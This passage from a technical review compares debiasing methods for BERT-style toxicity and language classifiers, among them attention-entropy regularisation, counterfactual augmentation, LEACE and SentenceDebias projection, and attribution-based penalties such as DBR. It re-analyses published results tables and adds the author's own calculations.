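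For example, suppose two heads give "article" 0.6 and "Emilia" 0.4, while a third gives "Emilia" 0.99 and "article" 0.01. "Emilia" has the higher average, 0.60. With β = 9, "article" gets 0.975 in the first two heads and has the higher average, 0.65, although each head still gives its larger weight to the same token as before (author's own calculation).

### Running time

Zayed and colleagues list the running time of EAT as 100% of ordinary training, compared with 200% to 208% for EAR and 237% to 285% for counterfactual augmentation. These totals exaggerate the difference because, for every method that requires retraining, they include the time to train an ordinary classifier, which Zayed and colleagues need to measure the change. A developer who wants only the debiased classifier can skip that step, so EAR takes about 100% to 108% and augmentation 137% to 185% (author's own calculation).

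EAT saves far more time when searching for a good setting. Each new value of α requires another training run, while each new value of β requires only another pass over the validation data and the templates. One ordinary run on Jigsaw took about 24 hours on an A100 GPU, so trying nine values of α with one seed takes at least 216 hours. EAT is also the only one of these methods that a developer can use on a finished classifier without its training data.

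### What the gender templates leave out

The main results cover only swaps of gender words in simple template sentences and leave out non-binary identities. The templates also cannot test EAR's main appeal, which is that it might reduce reliance on words nobody listed in advance, such as "football" in data about sexism. Wang and colleagues later tested an attention-entropy penalty on real comments and found mixed effects.

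Another problem is that, on Jigsaw, EAT narrowed the gap between the original and swapped wording for toxic templates but not for harmless ones. Zayed and colleagues infer that most of the bias there was in the toxic sentences. But false alarms on harmless sentences, such as "I am a gay man", motivated this line of work, and EAT did not make them more even between genders on Jigsaw.

Zayed and colleagues tested whether a β chosen for gender also helps other groups by measuring pinned AUC equality differences for other kinds of social bias. They compared EAT with other methods that modify a finished model, across the same 36 combinations, and EAT ranked first most often. AUC fell by at most 3.5% for every method except random perturbation. The rankings are some evidence that EAT does not need separate tuning for each group, although they do not show how large the improvements were.

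EAT still needs a list of gender words to choose β. A developer cannot avoid this by always using a value such as 0.5, because attention entropy sometimes needs to be raised and sometimes lowered. EAR needs no list for training, but Zayed and colleagues also used the gender templates to choose α, and any developer who tunes α for fairness will need similar test sentences.

A single β for the whole network also adjusts heads that don't cause the bias, if only some do. In *Working at Mila*, Zayed says a related 2024 paper shows that certain heads are responsible for bias and that removing them improves fairness. *Attention Pruning* (2025) uses an automated search to find such heads in language models that generate text. After the search removed heads to reduce gender bias, four other social biases also fell in every model, by up to 65%. For a classifier like RoBERTa, where both very even and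 very concentrated attention can raise demographic parity, choosing β separately for each head might show which heads are responsible.

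## Comparisons with data-based and projection-based debiasing on shared tests

Zayed and colleagues tested EAR mainly on template sentences about men and women. Wang and colleagues tried an attention-entropy penalty on real comments about race, gender and religion, alongside several methods that change the training data. In most of their tests, the penalty made predictions more sensitive to swapping group words, while counterfactual augmentation made them much less sensitive. There is less evidence on projection-based methods, and a search found no direct test of EAR against INLP, SentenceDebias or LEACE.

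### Attention entropy and changed data on real comments

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on comments from the Civil Comments and Jigsaw datasets that mention black or white people, men or women, or Christians, Muslims or Jews. They left out comments that insult these groups with slurs, because a slur can be a good reason to call a comment toxic. Each single-topic classifier trained for five epochs on 8,000 comments (6,300 for religion). The debiased classifiers used the same number of examples, so extra training cannot explain a gain from the penalty, though it might explain one in Attanasio and colleagues' experiments.

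Wang and colleagues reimplemented the penalty. They list the shared training settings but not the regularisation strength α, and they don't mention whether they kept the second softmax, without which the same α gives a far stronger penalty. Their results therefore apply to attention-entropy penalties in general, and it is unclear how close their version is to the original.

The table gives the results for BERT on Civil Comments. Group balancing evens out the number of training comments that mention each group. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The gaps are the group disparities from the background section. Individual unfairness is the average change in the predicted label's probability when the group words change. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

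| Topic | Method | Accuracy | Accuracy gap | False positive gap | False negative gap | Individual unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | None | 78.38 | 2.05 | 0.50 | 10.04 | 3.17 |
| Race | Group balancing | 79.25 | 3.10 | 0.25 | 10.46 | 3.79 |
| Race | Augmentation | 76.83 | 2.35 | 5.88 | 18.45 | 0.50 |
| Race | Dropout | 78.53 | 2.25 | 0.78 | 10.82 | 3.43 |
| Race | Attention entropy | 79.15 | 2.60 | 0.99 | 11.71 | 2.95 |
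| Gender | None | 88.05 | 3.30 | 0.03 | 11.98 | 0.66 |
| Gender | Group balancing | 87.25 | 2.80 | 1.73 | 5.38 | 0.42 |
| Gender | Augmentation | 86.70 | 3.60 | 2.00 | 7.57 | 0.50 |
| Gender | Dropout | 88.20 | 2.10 | 1.46 | 3.50 | 0.52 |
| Gender | Attention entropy | 87.67 | 2.05 | 0.10 | 7.11 | 0.67 |
| Religion | None | 85.93 | 18.07 | 5.77 | 30.90 | 1.27 |
| Religion | Group balancing | 86.83 | 13.53 | 11.53 | 30.31 | 2.01 |
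| Religion | Augmentation | 84.83 | 14.13 | 5.67 | 24.12 | 0.90 |
| Religion | Dropout | 85.03 | 15.67 | 5.93 | 27.16 | 1.51 |
| Religion | Attention entropy | 84.93 | 15.07 | 4.99 | 26.52 | 1.58 |

The entropy penalty lowered individual unfairness slightly for race, left it almost unchanged for gender and raised it for religion. Augmentation cut unfairness by 84% for race, 24% for gender and 29% for religion, but lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 1.6 points.

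Small differences in this table probably mean little, because each row seems to come from one training run per topic. Every accuracy for race on Civil Comments corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 4,000, which would be unlikely if the figures were averages over several runs (author's own inference). In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues averaged three runs of untreated BERT on the same race data and got an individual unfairness of 3.64, against 3.17 in the table. The penalty lowered unfairness for race from 3.17 to 2.95, which is less than half that difference.

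### Results for both models and datasets

Wang and colleagues also trained classifiers on all three topics together. That gives four classifiers on each dataset, and 24 comparisons between the penalty and ordinary training. These are the individual unfairness scores, in the order race / gender / religion:

| Dataset | Classifier | No debiasing | Attention entropy | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
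| Civil Comments | BERT | 3.17 / 0.66 / 1.27 | 2.95 / 0.67 / 1.58 | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.90 |
| Civil Comments | BERT, all topics | 3.99 / 0.96 / 1.76 | 4.98 / 0.96 / 2.10 | 0.60 / 0.46 / 0.71 |
| Civil Comments | RoBERTa | 2.56 / 0.60 / 1.55 | 3.82 / 0.69 / 1.75 | 0.82 / 0.42 / 1.19 |
| Civil Comments | RoBERTa, all topics | 4.14 / 0.95 / 2.35 | 4.46 / 1.09 / 2.57 | 1.13 / 0.55 / 1.18 |
| Jigsaw | BERT | 2.02 / 0.36 / 1.33 | 2.93 / 0.50 / 0.98 | 0.39 / 0.28 / 0.45 |
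| Jigsaw | BERT, all topics | 1.30 / 0.33 / 1.18 | 2.57 / 0.41 / 1.07 | 0.69 / 0.29 / 0.46 |
| Jigsaw | RoBERTa | 2.55 / 0.30 / 0.89 | 2.39 / 0.24 / 0.81 | 0.36 / 0.23 / 0.40 |
| Jigsaw | RoBERTa, all topics | 2.52 / 0.35 / 1.55 | 3.40 / 0.38 / 1.19 | 0.52 / 0.23 / 0.74 |

Augmentation reduced individual unfairness in all 24 cases. Wang and colleagues report that the penalty reduced it in 16.67% of cases on Civil Comments (two of twelve) and 50% on Jigsaw (six of twelve). In one of the two Civil Comments cases, unfairness is 0.96 both before and after, to two decimals. If that case is counted as a tie, the penalty reduced unfairness in 7 cases and increased it in 16.

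Its clearest favourable result was on Jigsaw, where it lowered the religion score for all four classifiers, but it raised that score for all four on Civil Comments.

The next table averages the scores over the twelve cases in each dataset (author's own calculations).

| Method | Individual unfairness, Civil Comments | Individual unfairness, Jigsaw | Change in accuracy, both datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
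| None | 2.00 | 1.22 | – |
| Group balancing | 2.36 | 1.17 | 0.0 |
| Augmentation | 0.75 | 0.42 | −0.7 |
| Dropout | 2.14 | 1.13 | 0.0 |
| Attention entropy | 2.30 | 1.41 | +0.1 |

On average, the penalty raised individual unfairness by about 15% on each dataset. Some of this increase may be noise from single runs. But Zayed and colleagues also found that most of their EAR classifiers treated sentences with swapped gender words slightly less equally than ordinary classifiers did. Two groups using different data and measures have therefore failed to find that an entropy penalty reliably makes a classifier less sensitive to swapped group words.

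As on Zayed and colleagues' templates, augmentation has an advantage because it trains on the kind of swap that the test measures. To test whether the penalty helps with words outside the augmentation list, researchers could augment the data for gender and race only, then measure individual unfairness for religion. Leaving out comments with slurs may also put the penalty at a disadvantage, because several of the tweets that EAR classified correctly in Attanasio and colleagues' examples use abusive words in jokes or song lyrics.

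### Equal treatment of swapped words, unequal error rates

Augmentation's advantage disappears on the group gaps. For each measure, this table counts the cases out of 24 in which a method did better than ordinary training, did worse or tied (author's own counts):

| Measure | Attention entropy: better / worse / tied | Augmentation: better / worse / tied |
|---|---|---|
| Individual unfairness | 7 / 16 / 1 | 24 / 0 / 0 |
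| Accuracy gap | 16 / 6 / 2 | 12 / 11 / 1 |
| False positive gap | 11 / 13 / 0 | 11 / 13 / 0 |
| False negative gap | 13 / 11 / 0 | 7 / 17 / 0 |

For race, augmentation widened the false positive gap in all eight cases and the false negative gap in seven. With BERT on Civil Comments, the false positive gap rose from 0.50 to 5.88 points and the false negative gap from 10.04 to 18.45. The accuracy gap stayed small, at 2.35, so the two error gaps must largely cancel out. If the share of toxic comments is similar for both groups, the classifier flags both toxic and harmless comments more often when they are about one group than when they are about the other (author's own inference).

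A classifier can treat the words "black" and "white" identically and still have different error rates for the two groups, because comments about them also differ in other words. Suppose that toxic comments about one group are mostly open insults, while those about the other are mostly insinuations. A classifier that ignores the group word will catch more of the insults. An ordinary classifier may partly compensate by scoring any comment that names the second group as more toxic. Augmentation removes that adjustment, so individual unfairness falls and the error gap grows. This is a conjecture, and checking it would require reading the comments that changed label.

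The penalty's best result is on the accuracy gap, which it narrowed in 10 of the 12 cases on Civil Comments. This is only weak evidence of a real benefit, because the cases share test comments and the pattern didn't hold on Jigsaw (six better, four worse, two tied). The false negative gaps on Jigsaw are particularly noisy. The accuracies for religion there are consistent with a test set of 600 comments, or 200 per religion. If a tenth of each religion's comments are toxic, one comment changes its false negative rate by five points (author's own calculation).

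Wang and colleagues conclude that no method consistently reduced every kind of bias. Developers who mainly want a classifier to treat otherwise identical comments equally have a good reason to choose augmentation. If they want equal error rates on real comments, neither method is a safe choice without testing on their own data.

### The FairLangProc case study

Pérez-Peralta and colleagues judged EAR much more favourably. To demonstrate their package FairLangProc, they fine-tuned BERT with eight debiasing methods on GLUE, a standard set of nine language tasks such as judging grammar or matching paraphrases. They ran each method once per task, for three epochs. They call EAR "a very appealing alternative" for people concerned about gender bias.

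They measured bias with WEAT 7, a word-association test that works like the SEAT tests described earlier but with single words. It uses eight male words, eight female words, eight words about mathematics and eight about the arts, and compares how close their vectors are. A positive score means the model associates men with mathematics and women with the arts, and a negative score means the reverse. The first and third columns below are their figures, apart from one corrected sign. The other columns are the author's calculations.

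| Method | GLUE average | GLUE average without WNLI | Average association | Average size of association, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4 | 81.7 | 0.244 | 0.244 |
| Augmentation | 77.5 | 82.0 | 0.127 | 0.151 |
| EAR | 78.8 | 81.6 | 0.049 | 0.247 |
| EAT | 74.8 | 79.3 | 0.095 | 0.204 |

Pérez-Peralta and colleagues print augmentation's average association as −0.127, but its nine scores average +0.127.

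EAR's higher GLUE average comes entirely from WNLI, a small task about what pronouns refer to. Without WNLI, EAR's average is 0.1 points below that of ordinary training. EAR raised WNLI accuracy from 38.0% to 53.5%, which is close to what guessing between two answers would give. All the WNLI accuracies in the study are multiples of 1/71, so the test set apparently has 71 examples, of which EAR got 38 right instead of 27. Other results for BERT on this task vary as much. *Debiasing Pretrained Text Encoders by Paying Attention to Paying Attention* (Gaci, Benatallah and colleagues, 2022) reports 45% for ordinary BERT, 25% after augmentation and 28% after SentenceDebias.

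EAR appears to reduce bias because its positive and negative association scores cancel in the average. Its scores were further from zero than plain BERT's on five of the nine tasks. On one of them, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, it scored −0.762, the largest score in either direction for any method. This score indicates a strong reversed stereotype and offsets several positive scores. EAR's average absolute score is 0.247, no better than plain BERT's 0.244 and the highest of the eight debiasing methods.

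Even the large scores could be due to chance. Randomly splitting the 16 gender words into two groups of eight would give scores with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so a score would need to be close to 1 or −1 to be statistically significant. None of the scores in the study is that large, even for BERT without debiasing (author's own calculation), so there was no clear gender association on this test for debiasing to remove.

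Pérez-Peralta and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept and recommend repeating it with several random seeds and a proper search for settings. The current results are not evidence that EAR reduces bias, but they do show that an entropy penalty can leave performance on ordinary language tasks almost intact, which fits the small accuracy changes in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

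FairLangProc also includes SentenceDebias, but the case study reports no results for it. The study does report results for an "embedding" method, which penalizes the distance between the vectors of paired words such as "he" and "she" during training. This method doesn't remove any directions from the vectors, so it isn't a projection method, though it could be mistaken for one.

### Projection and changed data on toxic comments

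Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, directly compared projection-based and data-based debiasing, but did not test EAR. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on Jigsaw comments that people had labelled by target group. For projection, they applied SentenceDebias either before or after fine-tuning. For the data-based method, they rewrote comments about each group to refer to the other groups, so that all groups appeared in similar contexts.

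To measure fairness, they used 55,476 test comments, balanced in the same way. The gaps below are absolute differences between marginalised and other groups, so zero is best. These are the results for BERT:

| Topic | Method | AUC | True positive gap | AUC gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | none | 0.830 | 0.036 | 0.010 |
| Gender | SentenceDebias before fine-tuning | 0.841 | 0.049 | 0.006 |
| Gender | SentenceDebias after fine-tuning | 0.478 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
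| Gender | rewritten comments | 0.837 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| Religion | none | 0.830 | 0.063 | 0.012 |
| Religion | SentenceDebias before fine-tuning | 0.833 | 0.084 | 0.017 |
| Religion | SentenceDebias after fine-tuning | 0.447 | 0.000 | 0.030 |
| Religion | rewritten comments | 0.837 | 0.011 | 0.001 |

Projection before fine-tuning kept the classifier accurate but widened the true positive gap for both topics. This fits Meade and colleagues' suspicion that fine-tuning lets a model relearn what projection removed. Projection after fine-tuning nearly eliminated the true positive gap, but only because the classifier could no longer recognise toxic comments about any group. Its AUC of 0.478 is slightly worse than guessing. Elsafoury and colleagues advise against using SentenceDebias this way.

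Training on the rewritten comments gave the best combination of results, with smaller gaps and a slightly higher AUC. As in the other studies, the test favours this method because the same procedure produced both the training and test comments.

The collapse after fine-tuning is surprising because LEACE reduced accuracy so little on biographies. One possible reason is that after fine-tuning, a classifier's vectors differ mainly along the direction that separates toxic from harmless comments. If swapping a group word also moves a vector along this direction, SentenceDebias may treat the direction as bias and remove it (author's own explanation). LEACE and INLP choose their directions differently, and their developers refitted or retrained the last layer in some of their experiments. The result is therefore strong evidence against this use of SentenceDebias but only weak evidence against projection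 in general.

### A related attention method against projection

Gaci and colleagues come closest to testing EAR against projection. Their method, AttenD, also changes attention through training. It adds a list of group words, such as "muslim, christian, jewish", after each training sentence and trains BERT so that every word of the sentence attends equally to each group word. A second loss term keeps the attention within the original sentence close to that of an unchanged copy of BERT.

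AttenD aims for equal attention to words for different groups. If "doctor" puts 0.02 of its attention on "he" and 0.02 on "she", that meets AttenD's aim even if the other 0.96 goes to a single word, whereas EAR would penalise such concentrated attention. AttenD also needs a list of group words, and it acts on BERT before fine-tuning for a particular task.

Gaci and colleagues fine-tuned the debiased models on HateXplain, a set of labelled posts from Twitter and Gab. They compared AttenD with SentenceDebias and with a 2021 method by Kaneko and Bollegala, which trains the model to shrink its projections onto bias directions. They measured bias with the three AUC measures from the background section, combining each over groups with a generalised mean that gives the most weight to the lowest-scoring groups. Two groups with AUCs of 0.9 and 0.5, for example, would score 0.57 instead of their ordinary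 average of 0.70.

| Method | Accuracy | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.783 | 0.698 | 0.800 | 0.379 |
| SentenceDebias | 0.791 | 0.689 | 0.725 | 0.583 |
| Kaneko and Bollegala | 0.797 | 0.705 | 0.789 | 0.512 |
| AttenD | 0.789 | 0.808 | 0.793 | 0.726 |

AttenD had by far the best subgroup and BNSP AUCs. It more reliably scored hateful posts about a group above harmless posts, whether the harmless posts were about the same group or about others. None of the three methods improved the BPSN AUC, which falls when harmless posts about a group score too high, the kind of error that motivated EAR. SentenceDebias made the BPSN AUC clearly worse.

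These results suggest that changing attention can do something that projection does not. Gaci and colleagues also found that SentenceDebias hardly changed how evenly words attend to different groups. On their scale, where 100 means identical attention to every group, BERT scored 82.3 originally, 82.9 after SentenceDebias and 93.8 after AttenD, which trains the model to even out this attention. But these results cannot replace a test of EAR, because AttenD equalises attention between listed groups, while EAR spreads each token's attention across all tokens in the input.

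We also can't infer how EAR would do against INLP from two studies that both test BLIND, because they score different things. BLIND reduces the weight of training examples on which a second network can predict the classifier's success, and needs no group labels. FairLangProc's case study scores word associations, while *BLIND* (2022) compares the method with INLP on predicting people's occupations. In that comparison, BLIND reduced one bias measure by 0.69%, against 0.55% for INLP, with a 3% loss in performance.

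### Choosing between EAR and projection without a direct test

Without a shared test, a developer can still compare what the methods need and what they promise:

| | EAR | Augmentation | INLP and LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information needed | task labels, plus test sentences if tuned for fairness | a list of group words and their replacements | a group label for each example used to fit the projection |
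| What it changes | attention in every layer | the training texts | the finished vectors, usually just before the last layer |
| Guarantee | none | with every text swapped, a pair's terms occur equally often with each label | LEACE: no linear predictor of the group beats a constant on the fitting data |
| Cost of a new setting | a full training run | a full training run, often on more texts | a new fit, and usually a new last layer |

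The biggest practical difference is that only EAR can be applied to a dataset whose problem words are unknown. In the football tweets from the background section, a projection fitted to gender labels would affect "commentator" only to the extent that the word's vector reflects gender. EAR would at least penalise concentrated attention in those tweets, though no published experiment shows that this reduces such errors.

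Projection comes with a proof, but the proof is narrow. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), a small neural network recovered the patient's sex from a chest X-ray model's vectors with an AUC of 0.994, even after LEACE had been applied to remove it. A linear classifier still scored 0.683, possibly because the researchers fitted LEACE to single records and tested it on averages for each patient. The neural network's result matters less for a text classifier with a linear last layer, which cannot exploit nonlinear traces in that layer. The linear classifier's result suggests that the projection should be fitted on the same kind of vectors that the classifier will use.

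Projection can also act more directly on swapped words. Suppose replacing "Christian" with "Muslim" moves every comment's vector by about the same amount in the same direction. Removing that direction then gives the last layer nearly identical vectors for the two versions. If the shift depends on the rest of the comment, some of the difference will remain. EAR has no step that brings the two versions' vectors closer, because evenly spread attention still carries the group word into the other tokens' vectors (author's own reasoning). This may be why neither Wang and colleagues nor Zayed and colleagues found consistent gains from entropy penalties when they swapped such words.

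Projection takes less work if the group labels already exist, because *LEACE* gives a formula for the projection, which avoids repeated training of the whole network. *Inference-Time Selective Debiasing to Enhance Fairness in Text Classification Models* (2024) applies LEACE to the last layer's vectors in trained text classifiers. If the layer after the projection is linear, a developer can merge the two into one set of weights, so the classifier runs as fast as before (author's own observation).

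For a known group with labelled examples, applying LEACE before the last layer is the better-supported choice, provided the developer rechecks error rates after retraining that layer. For unknown groups or topic words, EAR is worth testing, but the evidence is too limited to rely on it.

EAR acts during fine-tuning and LEACE afterwards, so a direct comparison could also test them together. Researchers could fine-tune BERT on Civil Comments with and without the EAR penalty, using the same number of epochs and at least five seeds for each. They could then fit LEACE to each classifier using race and gender labels, and retrain the last layer. Measuring bias for race and gender would show which method works better for known groups. Neither method would be given information about religion, so measuring bias there would show whether EAR helps where LEACE has no labels.

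## Penalties that find the words to suppress

EAR does not select particular words to suppress. Later penalties again do so, as Kennedy and colleagues' SOC penalty did in 2020, but they differ in how the words are chosen. Wang and colleagues still use a list of words for social groups. *DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) and *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni, 2026) instead choose words from each training text by their attribution, or estimated effect on the prediction.

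Take an invented tweet labelled sexist, "Women commentators are useless and ruin the football", and suppose that a classifier gives its words these attributions:

| women | commentators | are | useless | and | ruin | the | football |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The methods would treat this tweet differently:

| Method | Words it selects | What the penalty does |
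|---|---|---|
| EAR | none | evens out every token's attention, including that of "the" |
| Listed-word penalty | women | lowers the attribution of "women" |
| DBR | commentators, women, useless | makes the prediction similar with and without these words |
| Attribution-guided masking | commentators, women | lowers the attributions of both words |

The list gives the most precise target, but it misses "commentators" and "football". The automatic selectors find "commentators", but DBR also picks "useless", which is part of what makes the tweet an attack. With EAR, no one has to choose which words to suppress, but its penalty applies to "the" as well as "commentators", and nothing in its loss requires either word's influence to fall.

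### Penalising the attribution of listed words

Wang and colleagues add the average attribution of the listed words in a text to the loss. With $S_x$ as the set of listed words in text *x* and $a_t$ as the attribution of word *t*, this is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_C + \alpha\,\frac{1}{|S_x|}\sum_{t\in S_x}\lVert a_t\rVert.$$

In the example, only "women" is on the list, so the penalty is 0.30α. Some attribution methods give each word a vector instead of a single number, and the penalty then uses either the sum of the absolute entries (L1) or the vector's length (L2). Wang and colleagues tried several kinds of attribution:

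- attention, the weight that the word receives, which lies in the word's attention column, whereas EAR evens out rows;
- gradients, which measure how strongly the prediction reacts to a small change in the word's vector, and which some versions multiply by the vector itself (gradient times input);
- occlusion, the change in probability when they mask all the listed words at once.

They tried α values of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 and chose between them on validation data. Their criterion was the harmonic mean of accuracy *A* and fairness *F*, where *F* is 100 minus one of the unfairness measures:

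$$\frac{2AF}{A+F}.$$

They made this choice separately for each measure, so the classifier with the best false negative gap may not be the one with the best individual unfairness. An earlier study found that such penalties can harm both accuracy and fairness. Wang and colleagues attribute their better results to tuning for fairness instead of accuracy alone.

The criterion has a weakness when the measure is the false negative gap. A classifier that flags nothing misses every toxic comment about every group, so its gap is zero and its *F* is 100. Untreated BERT in the previous section had an accuracy of 88.05% on gender and a false negative gap of 11.98 points, for a harmonic mean of 88.0. The classifier that flags nothing would score higher if more than about 79% of the comments were harmless (author's own calculation). A smaller false negative gap is therefore an improvement only if the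 classifier still catches about as many toxic comments as before.

### Results for race and gender

Wang and colleagues report that the penalties consistently and substantially narrowed the false negative gap. They also narrowed the accuracy gap for gender and lowered individual unfairness for race, mostly with little loss of accuracy. For race, the exact figures are available for one kind of attribution, integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. These are averages over three runs of BERT on Civil Comments, converted so that lower is better:

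| Measure | No debiasing | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | 1.63 | 3.34 | 3.42 |
| False positive gap | 1.04 | 3.34 | 3.67 |
| False negative gap | 8.85 | 2.14 | 3.42 |
| Individual unfairness | 3.64 | 2.98 | 2.90 |

Accuracy fell from 79.0% to between 77.7% and 78.6%. The false negative gap shrank by more than half, but the accuracy and false positive gaps at least doubled, even though Wang and colleagues had chosen α to keep each of them small. The original table may contain a copying error, because the L1 penalty has the same gap figure and the same accuracy for two different gaps, and so does the L2 penalty.

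Their experiments also come closest to a direct comparison between listed-word penalties and an attention-entropy penalty. On the harmonic mean, the attribution penalties almost always matched or beat ordinary training and the older debiasing methods, including the entropy penalty. But the strength of the attribution penalties was chosen from five values, separately for each measure, while Wang and colleagues describe no such search for the entropy penalty, so some of the advantage may come from the tuning.

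An incomplete list did surprisingly little harm. For gender, Wang and colleagues cut the list from 222 words per gender to "he", "his", "him", "she" and "her", but still measured bias with the full list. Debiasing became slightly worse and accuracy slightly better. This looks better than Attanasio and colleagues' result, where SOC fell below plain BERT when its list lacked "woman" and "women". The difference may arise because pronouns are common enough to appear in many of the comments about men and women (author's own conjecture). Shortening the list is also an easier test than leaving out a whole group, and none of the five pronouns would have helped with the example tweet.

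### When the penalty hides the remaining bias

On BERT, penalising attention was among the most effective options. On RoBERTa, occlusion worked best, though often with a larger loss of accuracy. Wang and colleagues had found that the attention on a group word helps to detect biased predictions. In untreated BERT, this attention had a correlation of 0.62 with the individual unfairness of the comment, the same as occlusion. But debiasing BERT with an attention penalty made attention much less useful for detecting bias, while occlusion remained reliable.

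A likely reason is that the weight on "women" can fall while the word still influences the prediction through its value vector or through other tokens. Masking the word measures its effect by any route. EAR could have the same problem, because if training has evened out attention, a low weight on "women" is weak evidence of whether the word still matters (author's own inference). But Wang and colleagues also tested their detectors on classifiers debiased with older methods, and they report low correlations mainly where little individual unfairness remained, as after augmentation. This somewhat weakens the concern about EAR.

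In a small study with 48 comments about race, Wang and colleagues showed annotators several kinds of attribution and asked how biased each prediction looked. When annotators saw attention, their ratings had a correlation of 0.40 with measured unfairness, close to the best result of 0.43 for the absolute size of the occlusion effect. These classifiers had no attention penalty. An auditor who relied on attention to inspect a classifier trained with such a penalty could easily conclude that the bias had gone, even if it remained.

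### Combining a penalty with changed data

Wang and colleagues also combined a gradient-times-input penalty with methods that change the training data. Group-class balancing evens out both the number of comments about each group and the labels within each group. The table shows individual unfairness. The values for each method alone are this report's calculations from the published differences.

| Training data | Race: no penalty | Race: L1 | Race: L2 | Gender: no penalty | Gender: L1 | Gender: L2 |
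|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | – | 1.47 | 2.76 | – | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Group balancing | 4.50 | 0.01 | 2.16 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Group-class balancing | 3.05 | 0.00 | 2.11 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| Augmentation | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.37 |

Every combination did better than either of its parts. Augmentation alone still did better than either penalty alone, for both race and gender.

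The near-zero scores are hard to interpret. For race, group balancing alone scored 4.50 and the L1 penalty alone scored 1.47, so a combined score of 0.01 is a surprisingly large drop. A classifier that gives every comment the same probability would also score zero, and Wang and colleagues do not report accuracy for these combinations. The L2 results are more believable because the improvements are moderate. Wang and colleagues describe the experiments as preliminary.

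### DBR: comparing predictions with and without the chosen words

Li and colleagues developed divergence-based regularisation (DBR) for tasks that compare two sentences, such as deciding whether one follows from the other. Classifiers for this task often predict a contradiction just because they see "no" or "never". DBR works in three steps:

1. Fine-tune an ordinary BERT and use integrated gradients to find the three tokens with the largest attributions in each training text.
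2. Train a small network to predict the label from the vectors of these three tokens alone. If its probabilities vary a lot between labels, the text probably contains a shortcut. Li and colleagues rescale this variance to run from 0 to 1 within each batch and use it as the probability of masking.
3. Train a new BERT, mask the chosen tokens with this probability, and penalise any difference between the predictions for the original and the masked text.

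With *p* and *p̃* as the two predictions and *m* as their average, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_C + \lambda\left[\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,m)\right],$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. Suppose the example tweet gets a probability of 0.9 for "sexist", and only 0.5 after DBR masks "women", "commentators" and "useless". The term in brackets is then 0.102, and with λ = 1.5 it adds 0.153 to the loss (author's own calculation).

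Training can reduce this penalty by making the classifier less confident about the original or more confident about "… … are … and ruin the football". The second change helps if the classifier learns from "ruin", but it might just as well learn that "football" signals sexism.

Li and colleagues tested DBR on three tasks, each with an ordinary test set and harder sets on which common shortcuts fail. None involved hate speech. Hard masking means that DBR always masks the three tokens. The figures are percentages:

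| Task | Test set | BERT | DBR | DBR, hard masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | ordinary (MNLI) | 84.5 | 84.5 | 83.9 |
| Inference | HANS | 62.4 | 68.6 | 67.4 |
| Fact checking | ordinary (FEVER) | 85.6 | 86.4 | 85.4 |
| Fact checking | Symmetric 1 | 55.1 | 59.2 | 55.1 |
| Fact checking | Symmetric 2 | 63.1 | 66.4 | 64.9 |
| Paraphrases | ordinary (QQP) | 91.0 | 90.7 | 90.3 |
| Paraphrases | PAWS | 33.5 | 41.8 | 41.2 |

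DBR improved on BERT on all the harder sets and lost almost nothing on the ordinary ones. Its PAWS result is still worse than random guessing between two answers. An older method that gives less weight to easy examples reached 57.4% on PAWS, though it scored only 85.2% on the ordinary set. Another method did better than DBR on both fact-checking sets (63.3% and 68.4%). With hard masking, the gain on Symmetric 1 disappeared.

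Li and colleagues acknowledge that DBR can select words that carry meaning. In their example, "The movie I saw last night is so excellent", masking "excellent" removes the reason for the label. They introduced probabilistic masking partly to avoid this, but it is unclear why it would help here. The small network can predict the label confidently from "excellent", so the text gets a high variance and DBR masks the word often (author's own observation).

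The variance may not measure shortcuts. On MNLI, the small network reached 97.25% accuracy from three tokens, well above BERT's 84.5% on new texts. But the small network was tested on texts from the MNLI training set, and its inputs were BERT encoder vectors, which contain context from the rest of the text. If these vectors came from the BERT of step 1, that model had already trained on the same texts. A high variance may then mean only that BERT had learned the text well (author's own inference).

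For contradictions, the selected words included "not", "no" and "never", which are shortcuts in some sentences and essential in others. For entailment, they included uninformative words such as "the", "and" and "can". Ignoring such uninformative words changed the results by at most 0.3 points.

### Attribution-guided masking: a fixed share of every text

Harkare and colleagues wanted sentiment classifiers that still work on a kind of text they have not trained on. Their method computes gradient times input for each token's final vector and flags the tokens above the 75th percentile of absolute attribution, which is about a quarter of every text. With *M* as the set of flagged tokens, the loss is

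$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_C + \lambda_1\,\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}a_i^2.$$

In the example tweet, the flagged words are "commentators" and "women". With λ₁ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × (0.16 + 0.09)/2 = 0.0125. An optional extra term trains the model to keep the text's vector the same when plausible alternatives replace the flagged words.

Because the threshold is relative, the method always penalises the largest attributions, even when the text contains no shortcut. Harkare and colleagues observe that attribution becomes much flatter after training. In this respect the method is more like EAR, which evens out attention, than like a word list.

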